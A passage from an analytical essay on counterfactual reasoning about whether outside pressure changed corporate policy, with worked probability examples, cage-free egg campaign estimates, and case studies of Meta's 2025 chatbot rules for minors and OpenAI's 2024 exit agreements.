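The next task is to follow the consequences step by step. *Contrasting and combining the historical counterfactual method and the synthetic control method* (Podestà and Madia, 2025) describes how Frank Harvey did this for the Iraq war. He worked backwards from the invasion through the decisions of 2002 and 2003, found that they had wide support in both parties, and concluded that a Gore administration would almost certainly have made the same ones. An analyst can do the same for a company's announcement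 by listing the decisions behind it (commissioning a draft, approving it, setting a date) and asking who would have pushed for each one without the campaign.

Predicting what would have happened is as difficult as forecasting, so the best evidence is often a forecast made before the pressure began. A product roadmap from January that schedules the new policy for September is stronger evidence than an executive's recollection in April, because the roadmap's author did not know that a campaign was coming. Levy also advises limiting the prediction to a short period, since each extra month makes it more likely that unrelated events will affect the outcome.

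Some of those events may return history to its original course. After a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 led to escalation in Vietnam, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." Likewise, if a dozen employees are angry about the same practice and one decides not to leak it to a reporter, another may do so a month later. The analyst should therefore write at least two alternative histories, one in which the pressure never comes and one in which it comes later, and ask which fits the evidence better.

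### What "no campaign" removes

In a debate about the First World War, "without the assassination" could mean several things. Levy points out that the assassin might have missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, killed only his wife, or not fired after an earlier bomb failed, or there might have been no plot at all. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to each.

"Without the campaign" is just as vague. Suppose the NGO in the invented case had learned about the missing test results from an employee's leak.

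| What the analyst removes | What stays in place | What the company might have done |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two newspaper articles | The leak, the NGO's accusation, the open letter and the other article | Announced the policy on 24 March anyway |
| The leak | The NGO, the reporters and the other unhappy employees | Waited until somebody else leaked |
| The NGO's whole campaign | Other NGOs, the press and regulators | Adopted the policy in September |
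| All public campaigning on AI safety over the past decade | Customers and the engineers' own concerns | Never written the autumn draft |

All four answers could be correct. A donor deciding whether to fund this NGO needs the third row, while someone asking whether outside advocacy matters at all needs the fourth. Removing more of the advocacy from the counterfactual makes advocacy look more important but the answer harder to defend. Without a decade of campaigning, the company would have employed different people and faced different regulators, so the analyst could hold very little fixed.

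Counterfactuals can also produce trivial answers if every necessary condition counts as a cause. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, consider counterfactuals about necessary conditions among the most useful for testing a hypothesis about a single case, but any event has a great many necessary conditions. For example, the developer would not have published its test results if its founders had never met. Fearon discusses this as the problem of Cleopatra's nose, after Pascal's suggestion that a shorter one might have changed history. One solution he considers is to require that a cause also make the actual outcome more likely than its alternatives. This would exclude the founders' meeting, which made many policies possible without making any of them more likely than the others, but not a news story about missing test results, which makes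 a policy on test results more likely.

### The probability that the pressure was necessary

An analyst who has specified what to remove can express the remaining doubt as a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. For a company under pressure, this is

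PN = P(no change if there had been no pressure | pressure and change both happened).

Nobody can observe this directly, but under two assumptions it reduces to a formula that uses only observable rates:

PN = (P(change given pressure) − P(change without pressure)) ÷ P(change given pressure).

One assumption is exogeneity, or no confounding, which means that the companies under pressure would have changed at the same rate as the others if campaigners had left them alone. The other is monotonicity, which means that pressure never stops a company from making a change it would otherwise have made.

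Suppose 40% of companies change a policy within six months of a campaign, and 10% of companies without a campaign make the same change in six months. The formula gives (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, so the pressure was necessary for three quarters of the changes that followed a campaign.

If pressure sometimes backfires, monotonicity fails, and 75% is only the lowest possible value. This is why the boycott figures ranged from 55% to 100%. A failure of exogeneity is more serious because the true value could then be higher or lower than 75%. If campaigners chose companies that were already wavering, 20% of their targets might have changed without pressure, and the probability of necessity would fall to 50%. If they chose the most stubborn companies, of which only 4% would have changed without pressure, the probability would rise to 90%. Both situations would produce the same observed rates of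 40% and 10%. Tian and Pearl provide a correction for confounding, but it requires knowing how often companies would have changed without pressure, which the analyst doesn't know.

Published research gives little help in estimating how likely a policy change would have been without pressure. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy and found that all of them concerned attempts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups. None examined a campaign to change policy. An analyst studying a single AI developer therefore has to estimate this probability from the case itself, by Bayesian updating or by judgement.

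The formula also treats a policy change as a yes-or-no event, although a company might have adopted a weaker rule without the campaign. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the measure to outcomes that vary by degree. An analyst could then distinguish the probability that the company would have done nothing from the probability that it would have promised to publish test results only "where practicable".

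### When more than one cause was enough

The usual starting point for counterfactual theories of causation is to ask whether the change would have happened "but for" the pressure. The philosophers Collins, Hall and Paul describe the standard example as two events that both occur, where the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The test works badly when a company had more than one sufficient reason to act.

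Suppose that on the morning the NGO publishes its accusation, a hospital group threatens to cancel its contract unless the developer releases its test results. Either would have been enough to make the chief executive give in, so her decision is overdetermined. Taking away just one would not have changed it, so under the but-for test neither caused the policy, even though together they plainly did.

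In preemption, one cause takes effect before another can. The chief executive reads the NGO's accusation and signs the policy on 20 March, while a letter from the hospitals is still in the post. Only the accusation influences her, but without it the letter would have led her to sign the same policy a week later. Under the but-for test, the accusation again does not count as a cause of the policy, although the test does show that it affected the date.

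The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a different test in *Causation in the Law* (1959), which Richard Wright developed in the 1980s under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough. The philosopher J. L. Mackie developed a similar theory, in which Baumgartner describes causes as still being difference-makers for their effects. A cause makes a difference to whether its particular set is sufficient, so the outcome can still occur without it.

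In the overdetermined case, two sets of conditions are each sufficient for the policy change: the NGO's accusation with an executive who fears bad press, and the hospitals' threat with an executive who fears losing customers. Each pressure is a necessary part of its own set, so both count as causes. Mayne's package of causes, used to test whether a campaign contributed to an outcome, has the same structure.

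Preemption still complicates the test. The hospitals' letter and an executive's fear of losing customers seem to form a sufficient set, even though she had not opened the letter. Wright answers that every condition in the set must actually have been met, including that she had read the letter. This gives the right result, but the analyst must first use process tracing to find out which process ran to completion.

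The NESS test also sets a very low bar for what counts as a cause. If 3,000 employees sign a letter and 500 signatures would have been enough, each signature is a necessary part of some sufficient set of 500. Every signatory is then a cause of the new policy, which is little help to a funder choosing between organisations. The test also assumes that analysts know which conditions are sufficient, but they can usually say only that an accusation and a worried executive often lead to a new policy.

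### Counting the months gained

A campaign may have changed when a company adopted a policy, even if the company would have adopted it anyway. Epidemiologists face the same issue with diseases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes how Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished cases in which, without the exposure, the disease would not have occurred when it did from the smaller group in which it would not have occurred at all by the end of the study. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts accept either kind of case as causation.

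The formula for the probability of necessity can give zero even when pressure made a company adopt a policy sooner. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* demonstrates this with two pairs of twins, and the example carries over to companies. Suppose company A faces a campaign and adopts a policy in month 3, while its twin faces none and adopts the policy in month 21. Company B also faces a campaign, but neither B nor its twin ever adopts the policy. A study that ends after 24 months finds that half of the companies that faced a campaign adopted the policy, as did half of those that didn't. The formula therefore gives a probability of zero, even though the campaign brought A's policy forward by 18 months.

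Estimating how much sooner a company adopted a policy because of a campaign requires an assumption about how long it would otherwise have waited. Suppose a company without the policy has a 5% chance of adopting it each month. The expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months, so a campaign that secures adoption immediately gains 20 months on average. About half of such companies would have adopted the policy within 14 months, but the average is higher because a minority would have waited much longer.

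Now suppose that a law will force adoption by month five. The campaign is certain to gain the first month. It gains the second only if the company would not have acted in the first, which has a probability of 0.95, and so on:

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ ≈ 4.5 months.

| Monthly chance of adoption without the campaign | Expected gain with no law | Expected gain if a law forces adoption by month five |
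|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 months | 4.8 months |
| 5% | 20 months | 4.5 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 4.1 months |

If no law is coming, the gain depends heavily on a monthly chance that nobody can measure well. A legal deadline makes the gain much smaller but easier to estimate. The right-hand column applies only if the law would have passed without the campaign, so the analyst has to check this before using it. If the campaign helped pass the law, the deadline would have been less certain without the campaign, and 4.5 months is too low.

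In the same model, the probability of necessity falls as the period gets longer, so any estimate of it needs a time limit. If the company had a 5% chance of adopting a policy each month with no law, the chance that it would still have none is 95% after one month, 74% after six and 29% after two years. A campaign was therefore probably necessary for the company to have a policy within six months, but probably not for it to have one within two years.

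A constant monthly chance of acting is a simplification. A company that announces its policies at an annual conference has almost no chance of acting in most months and a large chance in the month of the conference. Some companies would never have acted without the pressure. If there is any chance of that, the expected wait is infinite, so the analyst has to cut it off at some date, such as when the model concerned goes out of use.

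### Estimates for cage-free egg campaigns

Animal welfare charities have used this kind of reasoning more than most advocates. Since 2005, they have persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and evaluators have tried to work out how much of this would have happened anyway. The most detailed attempt is *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (Šimčikas, 2019), written for the research group Rethink Priorities.

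He first estimated how many hens supplied the companies: 210–270 million in the United States and 100–300 million elsewhere. Some would have been cage-free without any campaign, because of state laws or because shops already sold cage-free eggs. He put their share at 18–26% in the United States and 20–50% elsewhere, which left 240–390 million hens that the promises should affect each year. Like most of his figures, these are subjective 90% confidence intervals, meaning he thought each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

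He then estimated that companies would keep their promises for 48–84% of the hens covered. In Europe, only two of the 76 promises that had already fallen due had no reported progress. In the United States, the cage-free share of laying hens had risen from 5.7% at the start of 2016 to 19.8% in June 2019, but it would have to reach 62–80% by 2026 for every company to comply.

The biggest uncertainty was how long the promises would make a difference. Šimčikas chose a range of 4 to 36 years, with a mean of 15. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, whereas the top of the range for compliance is less than twice the bottom. Other evaluators had reached much lower figures:

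| Estimate | Years gained | What the evaluator imagined away |
|---|---|---|
| Capriati (2018) | 1 | One charity, The Humane League, with other groups still campaigning |
| Bollard (2016) | 5 | The corporate campaigns, with undercover investigations of farms still taking place |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 1.6 to 14, mean 5.6 | The corporate campaigns, with undercover investigations still taking place |
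| Rethink Priorities (2019) | 4 to 36, mean 15 | The corporate campaigns and the undercover investigations |

Much of the disagreement is about what "no campaign" means. Capriati's estimate of one year and Šimčikas's estimate of 15 could both be right, because other charities would have done The Humane League's work if it were absent, but nobody would have replaced the whole movement. Šimčikas counted the cost of the investigations, so his "no campaign" scenario had to exclude them too, and without them shoppers would have had less reason to demand cage-free eggs.

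Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at the funder Open Philanthropy, called his own five-year estimate "very conservative". He cited a March 2015 report in which a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills largely endorsed "enriched" cages as an alternative to cage-free systems. The report is good counterfactual evidence because it records what large buyers were considering shortly before many of them made their promises. It also suggests that without the campaigns, some companies might have settled for a weaker policy instead of adopting the same one later.

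The treatment of laws is less convincing. Šimčikas stopped counting a promise's effect once a law required the same thing, much as the deadline in month five cuts off the gain in the earlier example. He acknowledged that promises may have made such laws easier to pass, since companies that have already agreed to change have less reason to oppose them, but he left this out for simplicity. This omission biases his estimate downward. The estimate may also be biased upward, because Animal Charity Evaluators credits work on a 2008 California ballot measure with leading to McDonald's promise in 2015. Some of the apparent effect of the corporate campaigns may therefore be due to the campaign for that law.

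His compliance figures assume that charities would spend little on holding companies to their promises, although he expected them to spend a good deal. He admitted that this scenario would probably never happen. Compassion in World Farming, one of the charities involved, said that following up on a commitment made up half its total cost.

Šimčikas estimated the average effect of past spending and warned that an additional donation might achieve less. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* therefore multiplies his cage-free figure by one fifth, reducing it from 54 years of chicken life per dollar to 10.8. This adjustment applies to future donations and does not change the estimate of how far past campaigns brought the promises forward.

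## Meta's chatbot rules for minors, 2025

In August 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said it had cut passages from its internal chatbot rules after a reporter asked about them. Companies rarely come this close to explaining why they deleted a rule, and the evidence that outsiders caused this deletion is unusually strong. Over the next five months Meta also restricted teenagers' use of its chatbots much more broadly, but by then it faced pressure from so many sources that it is hard to establish how much the reporter contributed.

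### From the reporter's questions to the deletion

The rules were in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. The document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The public learned of this on 14 August 2025 from Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025).

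The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, gave the order of events. Reuters obtained the document and sent Meta questions in the first half of August. Meta then removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was authentic and that the passages were gone, and Reuters published afterwards. Horwitz did not give exact dates for the questions or the deletion, so they could have been anywhere from a few hours to about two weeks apart.

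Senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to Meta on 8 September that it had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public, but in Horwitz's account the deletion came before publication. An analyst who asked only what would have happened without the article would therefore wrongly conclude that Reuters had made no difference. The counterfactual has to remove the whole investigation, because Meta could tell from Reuters's questions that an article was probably coming.

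Stone's statement is close to a smoking gun, because a company has little reason to credit a reporter with a change it was making anyway. It is slightly weaker because Horwitz paraphrased the part linking the deletion to the questions. He quoted Stone directly only as saying that the examples and notes were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies, and have been removed." Horwitz also relied on Meta for the timing of the deletion, so the order of events and the company's account are largely the same piece of evidence and should count only once. Still, if Meta had removed the passages in July, Stone would have had good reason to say so.

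Meta deleted only some of the passages Reuters asked about, and Stone said that others were unchanged. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a companion story, adds that chatbots could still give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults. A general rewrite would probably have changed some of these rules too, so the narrow deletion looks more like a response to a specific complaint, with Meta removing the passages it could least defend. It also suggests that a reporter's questions were not enough by themselves to force a change, since Meta kept other rules that Reuters had asked about.

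An earlier draft without the passages would overturn this verdict. Stone said that Meta was revising the document, but he did not say when the revision began, and the company refused to give Reuters the new version. On 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and redline, and records of who decided on the change, when and why. Meta turned over some materials, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, but published accounts describe no such draft. Their silence is mild evidence that none existed, since Meta would have had a good reason to publish it.

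By the end of September, Business Insider had obtained revised guidelines for the contractors who trained the chatbots. TechBriefly (2025) reports that the guidelines barred romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. This supports Meta's claim that it had changed its rules, but not its account of when it changed them. The guidelines also don't establish how the chatbots behaved, since Stone admitted that Meta had enforced its existing ban on such conversations inconsistently.

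### Earlier pressure on the same subject

Meta may have been responding to pressure from the spring. In April, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described sexual roleplay between Meta's assistant and test accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Senators wrote to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg on 29 April, in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025). In May, 28 state attorneys general asked whether Meta would halt access to sexual roleplay and gave it until 10 June to answer, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Address AI Sex Exploitation* (2025). This pressure concerned the same subject as the deleted passages, so it could explain the narrow deletion just as well as Reuters' questions can.

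The spring pressure explains the timing less well. The passages remained in place for more than three months after the Journal's story and at least seven weeks after the attorneys general's deadline. That pressure was evidently not enough by itself to get them removed, though it may have made Meta quicker to give in in August.

A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence from timing is. Suppose Meta was going to delete the passages anyway, on a random day between the Journal's story and the end of 2025, a period of about 250 days. The chance that it would do so in the first two weeks of August is about 6%. If Reuters' questions prompted the deletion, that chance might be 80%. The likelihood ratio is then about 14, so starting from even odds, the probability that the questions determined the date is 93%.

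The coincidence would be less surprising if the leak and the deletion had a common cause. For example, an employee might have leaked the document because colleagues were already arguing about rewriting it. Raising the 6% to 30% to allow for this lowers the result to 73%. Both figures concern only the date of the deletion, and Meta might still have deleted the passages later without the Reuters report.

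According to The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg approved barring teenagers' accounts from user-made chatbots in late 2024, after safety staff had enlisted senior executives in a long lobbying effort. The newspaper began its tests in January 2025 and published its story in April. Within days, 404 Media found that accounts registered to minors could no longer open AI Studio, where users create and find chatbots. The Journal's story may have hastened the block, but it cannot have caused the original decision.

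The case that the Journal influenced Meta is stronger for another change. After the newspaper shared its findings, Meta created a separate version of its assistant that refused to go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers. However, reporters' inquiries did not always lead to changes. In February the Journal sent Meta transcripts from a sexualised chatbot called "Submissive Schoolgirl", and users could still reach it two months later.

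### The wider changes for teenagers

On 29 August, two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta announced broader restrictions. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025) reported that the company would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. Meta called these measures interim. It would also limit teenagers to certain AI characters. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the updates were "already in progress", much as OpenAI had claimed in 2024 that it was already repairing its exit agreements. The phrase could mean that Meta planned the updates before the scandal, or only that it had started work that week.

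The Reuters report could explain the new limits on romance, but it was not about self-harm. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* describes a closer match for the self-harm changes, a Washington Post report that Meta's chatbots had coached teenage accounts through suicide. OpenAI is a partial comparison because it announced parental controls in the same period, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, although the Reuters document did not concern its products. Criticism of chatbots in general could therefore lead a developer to protect teenagers, and Meta might have made some of its changes without the Reuters report.

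When Meta made its announcement, Hawley had already opened his Senate inquiry and 44 state attorneys general had written to the industry. Hawley's letter was a direct response to the reporting on Meta's rules, so any influence it had was part of the chain of events that Reuters started. Later pressures had more mixed origins. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots in the first half of September. Robbie Torney (2025), of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, cited the inquiry in Senate testimony on 16 September. *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (Axios, 2025) reports that it covered seven companies. On 18 September, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta, citing parents' testimony about their children's suicides (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents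 from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, Senator Hawley's office, 2025).

In October, Meta announced parental controls for its chatbots, according to Fortune (2025). By mid-November, California had a new law on chatbot safety and senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who had sued Meta in 2023 over child safety on its platforms, was preparing for a trial in February. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

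| Change at Meta | Pressures added since the previous change | Case for crediting Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the romance passages, early August 2025 | Reuters' questions | Strong |
| New training and fewer characters for teenagers, 29 August | Reuters' article, the Senate inquiry, the letter from 44 attorneys general, the Washington Post report | Good on romance, weak on self-harm |
| Parental controls, October | The FTC inquiry, the Senate hearing and Hawley's wider demand for documents | Weak |
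| Removal of teenagers' access, January 2026 | The dispute over court records and the approaching trial in New Mexico | Very weak |

The January change may have been overdetermined, since Meta faced lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, and removing any one of these pressures would have left the other two. Markey had asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and he repeated the request in September 2025. The new policy matched his demand almost exactly, but Meta had ignored it for two years, so the match alone is not enough to credit him with the change.

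### What the New Mexico case disclosed

Torrez's lawsuit uncovered evidence that no reporter had obtained. Meta argued in October 2025 that chatbots were irrelevant to the case and that it could not produce the records in time, but the state won that dispute at a hearing on 7 November. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal Meta messages that a filing made public on 26 January 2026. Most of the messages it describes date from early 2024, about 18 months before the deletion.

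In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. The company's global safety head agreed with him. In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The same exchange mentioned work on romance chatbots that would be available to users under 18. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned in an email of an "inevitable societal backlash".

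Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He pointed to messages in which colleagues reported that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage chatbots for romance. The documents cited in the filing included nothing Zuckerberg had written, so his position is known only through colleagues, some of whom may have used his name to end an argument.

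The messages slightly strengthen the verdict on the August deletion. Stone had called the passages errors, which a routine review might well have caught. But staff were working on romance chatbots for teenagers in 2024, while colleagues were pressing for tighter controls, so Meta was less likely to drop the passages unprompted. Clegg's email suggests that at least one senior executive had foreseen the bad publicity long before August 2025, yet that risk did not lead Meta to change the rules until a reporter had the document.

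None of the messages in Reuters' account concerns the deletion. The state's lawyers also chose them to show that Meta had neglected children, so they would have had no reason to file a July 2025 draft that showed Meta fixing its rules, although Meta did have a reason to produce one. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist, told the court in February that internal documents showed Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). His testimony doesn't explain why Meta deleted the passages.

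Meta's own staff deserve some of the credit for the wider changes. The messages show that employees had asked for parental controls by March 2024, 19 months before Meta announced such controls. The outsiders probably helped by strengthening the position of these employees, whose proposals had already failed once.

On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The decree lasts five years, and Meta has said it will appeal (Hay, Knauth and Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). If the order stands, it will be reason enough for Meta to keep such a ban in that state, so nobody will be able to tell whether the change that Reuters prompted would have lasted there without the order. Meta would also have to report in writing twice a year on its compliance with each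 measure (KANW, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). These reports could be better evidence of what its chatbots do than the wording of an internal document.

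## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said that staff had already spent about a month fixing the paperwork. Leaked exit papers make it possible to check part of that claim. OpenAI also widened its concessions twice in five days, which helps separate the changes it may already have been planning from those it probably was not.

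### What departing staff had to sign

Vested equity is a stake in a company that an employee has fully earned, usually by working there for a set period. At OpenAI it took the form of profit participation units, which are claims on future profits. According to posts by the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, reproduced in *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024), many employees received more of their pay in units than in salary, and they could sell the units only at tender offers, the occasional sales that OpenAI hosted.

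People joining OpenAI agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. A general release normally just gives up legal claims, but OpenAI's also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality clause covered the agreement itself, so signatories could not explain their silence. The terms mattered for safety because former researchers are among the few people who know how a developer handles dangerous systems.

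Vox later described documents that gave two departing employees only seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 online post, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed.

### From the first report to the release

Vox published its first report on Friday 17 May. Piper and a colleague had contacted OpenAI beforehand, but the company did not respond in time. According to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), a spokesperson said in a statement sent after publication that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether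 it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." She also asked whether OpenAI would hold former staff to the agreements they had signed, and the spokesperson referred her back to the statement.

On 18 May, Altman posted that he had not known about the equity provision and should have. He said the team was "already in the process of fixing the standard exit paperwork" and had been for about a month. He added that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

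Vox published its second report, with documents, on 22 May. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and vice president of people Diane Yoon had signed a letter that required a departing employee to sign a release or lose any vested units. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. The same day as the Vox report, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where the promise was mutual. OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled their units and would not, whether or not they had signed the papers.

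### Looking for evidence of the earlier repair

Altman's post could be accurate and the reporting could still have made a difference. The three possibilities are the same as in the worked example in the account of process tracing, which used invented numbers. Each should have left different evidence.

| Explanation | What should exist | What has come to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would have kept the terms without the reporting | Old papers in use until the report, and no redrafting | Papers with the old terms dated 29 April |
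| OpenAI had already scheduled the repair for May | A draft with a launch date, or an instruction to stop using the old papers | Neither |
| OpenAI had begun a repair, and the reporting hastened or widened it | An undated or narrower draft, then concessions that went beyond it | No draft, but two executives' statements and wider concessions on 18 and 22 May |

All the evidence for a repair comes from what OpenAI's leaders said after the first report. Euronews (2024) and Zee News' *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity* reported the repair but relied only on Altman's post. Kwon's message to employees, which leaked to Vox, adds a little more evidence. He wrote that the team "did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for the delay. Some of the employees reading it would have known whether that was true, so a false claim would have been riskier there than in public. However,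 Kwon's own signature was on one of the letters, and he and Altman may have got the date from the same colleague. Even if the team had noticed the clause by then, it may not have started replacing it.

The exit papers are better evidence because staff wrote them before anyone needed to defend them. Papers dated 29 April and signed by chief operating officer Brad Lightcap still bound a departing employee to lifelong silence. That was about a week and a half after the discovery Kwon described, but it doesn't refute him, since lawyers can take weeks to rewrite a contract. Suppose, for illustration, that the old terms had a 60% chance of still being in use on 29 April if the company had begun revising them, and a 95% chance if it had not. Finding the old terms in use would then lower the probability that a revision had begun only from 50% to 39%. Papers from the week before the report would be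 much more informative.

Once staff knew that the threat was wrong, OpenAI could have ended it with one email to the human resources department, without waiting for a new contract. No such email has come to light. OpenAI has said that it noticed the problem in February and began updating the exit papers in April. If so, it kept using the old terms for at least two months after it knew about them. Vox quoted emails from that spring in which company representatives insisted on the seven-day deadline and warned that refusing to sign could affect a departing employee's equity.

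OpenAI also missed two chances to say that it was already changing the policy, first in reply to a reporter before publication and again on the Friday night, when Piper asked whether the policy had changed. The first omission is easy to excuse because OpenAI had launched a new model on the Monday and two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. The second is harder to excuse because the spokesperson was by then answering questions about the policy, though she may not have known what the lawyers were doing.

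The signatures that Vox published are mainly evidence about Altman's claim that he did not know about the provisions. Gizmodo took them to suggest that he did. A signature proves that he approved a document, but executives sign many papers they have not read closely. His ignorance matters to the test because it would explain why nobody began fixing the terms before 2024. If OpenAI's leaders had known about the terms for a year or more and accepted them, they would have needed a new reason to change them that spring.

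It is also unclear what the repair would have changed. In his post, Altman called the equity provision a mistake but did not promise to stop asking departing staff for non-disparagement agreements. The only revision that Vox documented from before the report was for the man with a lawyer, and it replaced one financial threat with another. Lawyers revising the standard papers might have deleted the sentence about cancelling units but kept the lifelong ban on criticism. In that case, Altman could have been telling the truth about the repair even though it would have left departing staff no freer to criticize OpenAI.

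OpenAI was probably already making a modest fix to the agreement, since two executives said so and one of them said it to colleagues who could have contradicted him. There is little reason to think that OpenAI had scheduled the fix for the third week of May. The version history of the standard exit agreement from February to May would settle most of these questions, and OpenAI had a good reason to publish it if it supported Altman's account.

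### Equity, new papers and old signatures

Even a finished draft would explain only part of what OpenAI did. The company made three separate changes: it promised not to cancel vested equity, removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and released people who had already signed such clauses.

OpenAI made its promise about equity within hours of the first report. Its representatives had been telling departing employees the opposite that spring, so the reporting almost certainly determined the date. Without it, a revision of the standard exit papers would probably have included the same promise eventually, at least for future leavers. The reporting also made the promise public, so former employees could hold the company to it.

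The reporting's effect on the new exit papers is less certain. It probably led OpenAI to issue them sooner, and it may also have led the company to remove a clause that the repair would have kept.

Releasing former employees was a separate step from redrafting the contract, because a new standard contract applies only to people who leave after the company adopts it. OpenAI could have finished its redraft in April and left hundreds of existing agreements in force. Its offers to people who had already signed also grew too quickly to look planned. It offered them nothing on 17 May, an invitation to contact Altman on 18 May, and a general release on 22 May. Former employees were publicly asking for a general release, so if Altman had already planned one, he had a strong reason to announce it in his apology. OpenAI probably decided on it in the four days after the apology.

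During those days, former employees told Piper they wanted an unambiguous release and the right to sell their units. Sources inside OpenAI told Vox the first report had caused an uproar among current staff, who had their own units to worry about. Vox was also questioning the company about the documents. OpenAI announced the release on the day Vox published the documents, so Vox's questions are a more likely cause than its article, as reporters' questions were when Meta deleted its chatbot rules.

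Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the pressure came from staff and how much from reporters. Piper wrote that nobody she spoke to at the company had given the release requirement much thought, so most of the staff's anger resulted from the reporting, and the split matters less for the larger question. OpenAI was also dealing with Leike's public criticism of its safety culture and a dispute over a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson. Those troubles made another scandal more damaging, but they did not concern exit papers and on their own would not have led OpenAI to release anyone from a contract.

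In practice, the release was uneven. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) collects accounts from people who received it. William Saunders, a former employee, reported that his email said OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Beth Barnes, who had left to run an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was unsure whether her release was legally binding, since the original agreement required both parties to sign any change. Jeremy Schlatter noticed that he was still forbidden to mention the original agreement, and he had to ask for permission to do so.

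When *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* was published, only five people had publicly reported being released. Silence was weak evidence that the others were still bound, because some may have had Schlatter's problem. Piper later said she was confident OpenAI had widely retracted the agreements. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it but could get a release by asking.

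OpenAI kept one source of leverage over former employees, which was its control over who could sell equity in tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not promise to let everyone sell. CNBC then reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Piper had called on OpenAI to stop using tender offers as a threat, so even that week the company did not meet all of its critics' demands.

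### The people who refused and the people who leaked

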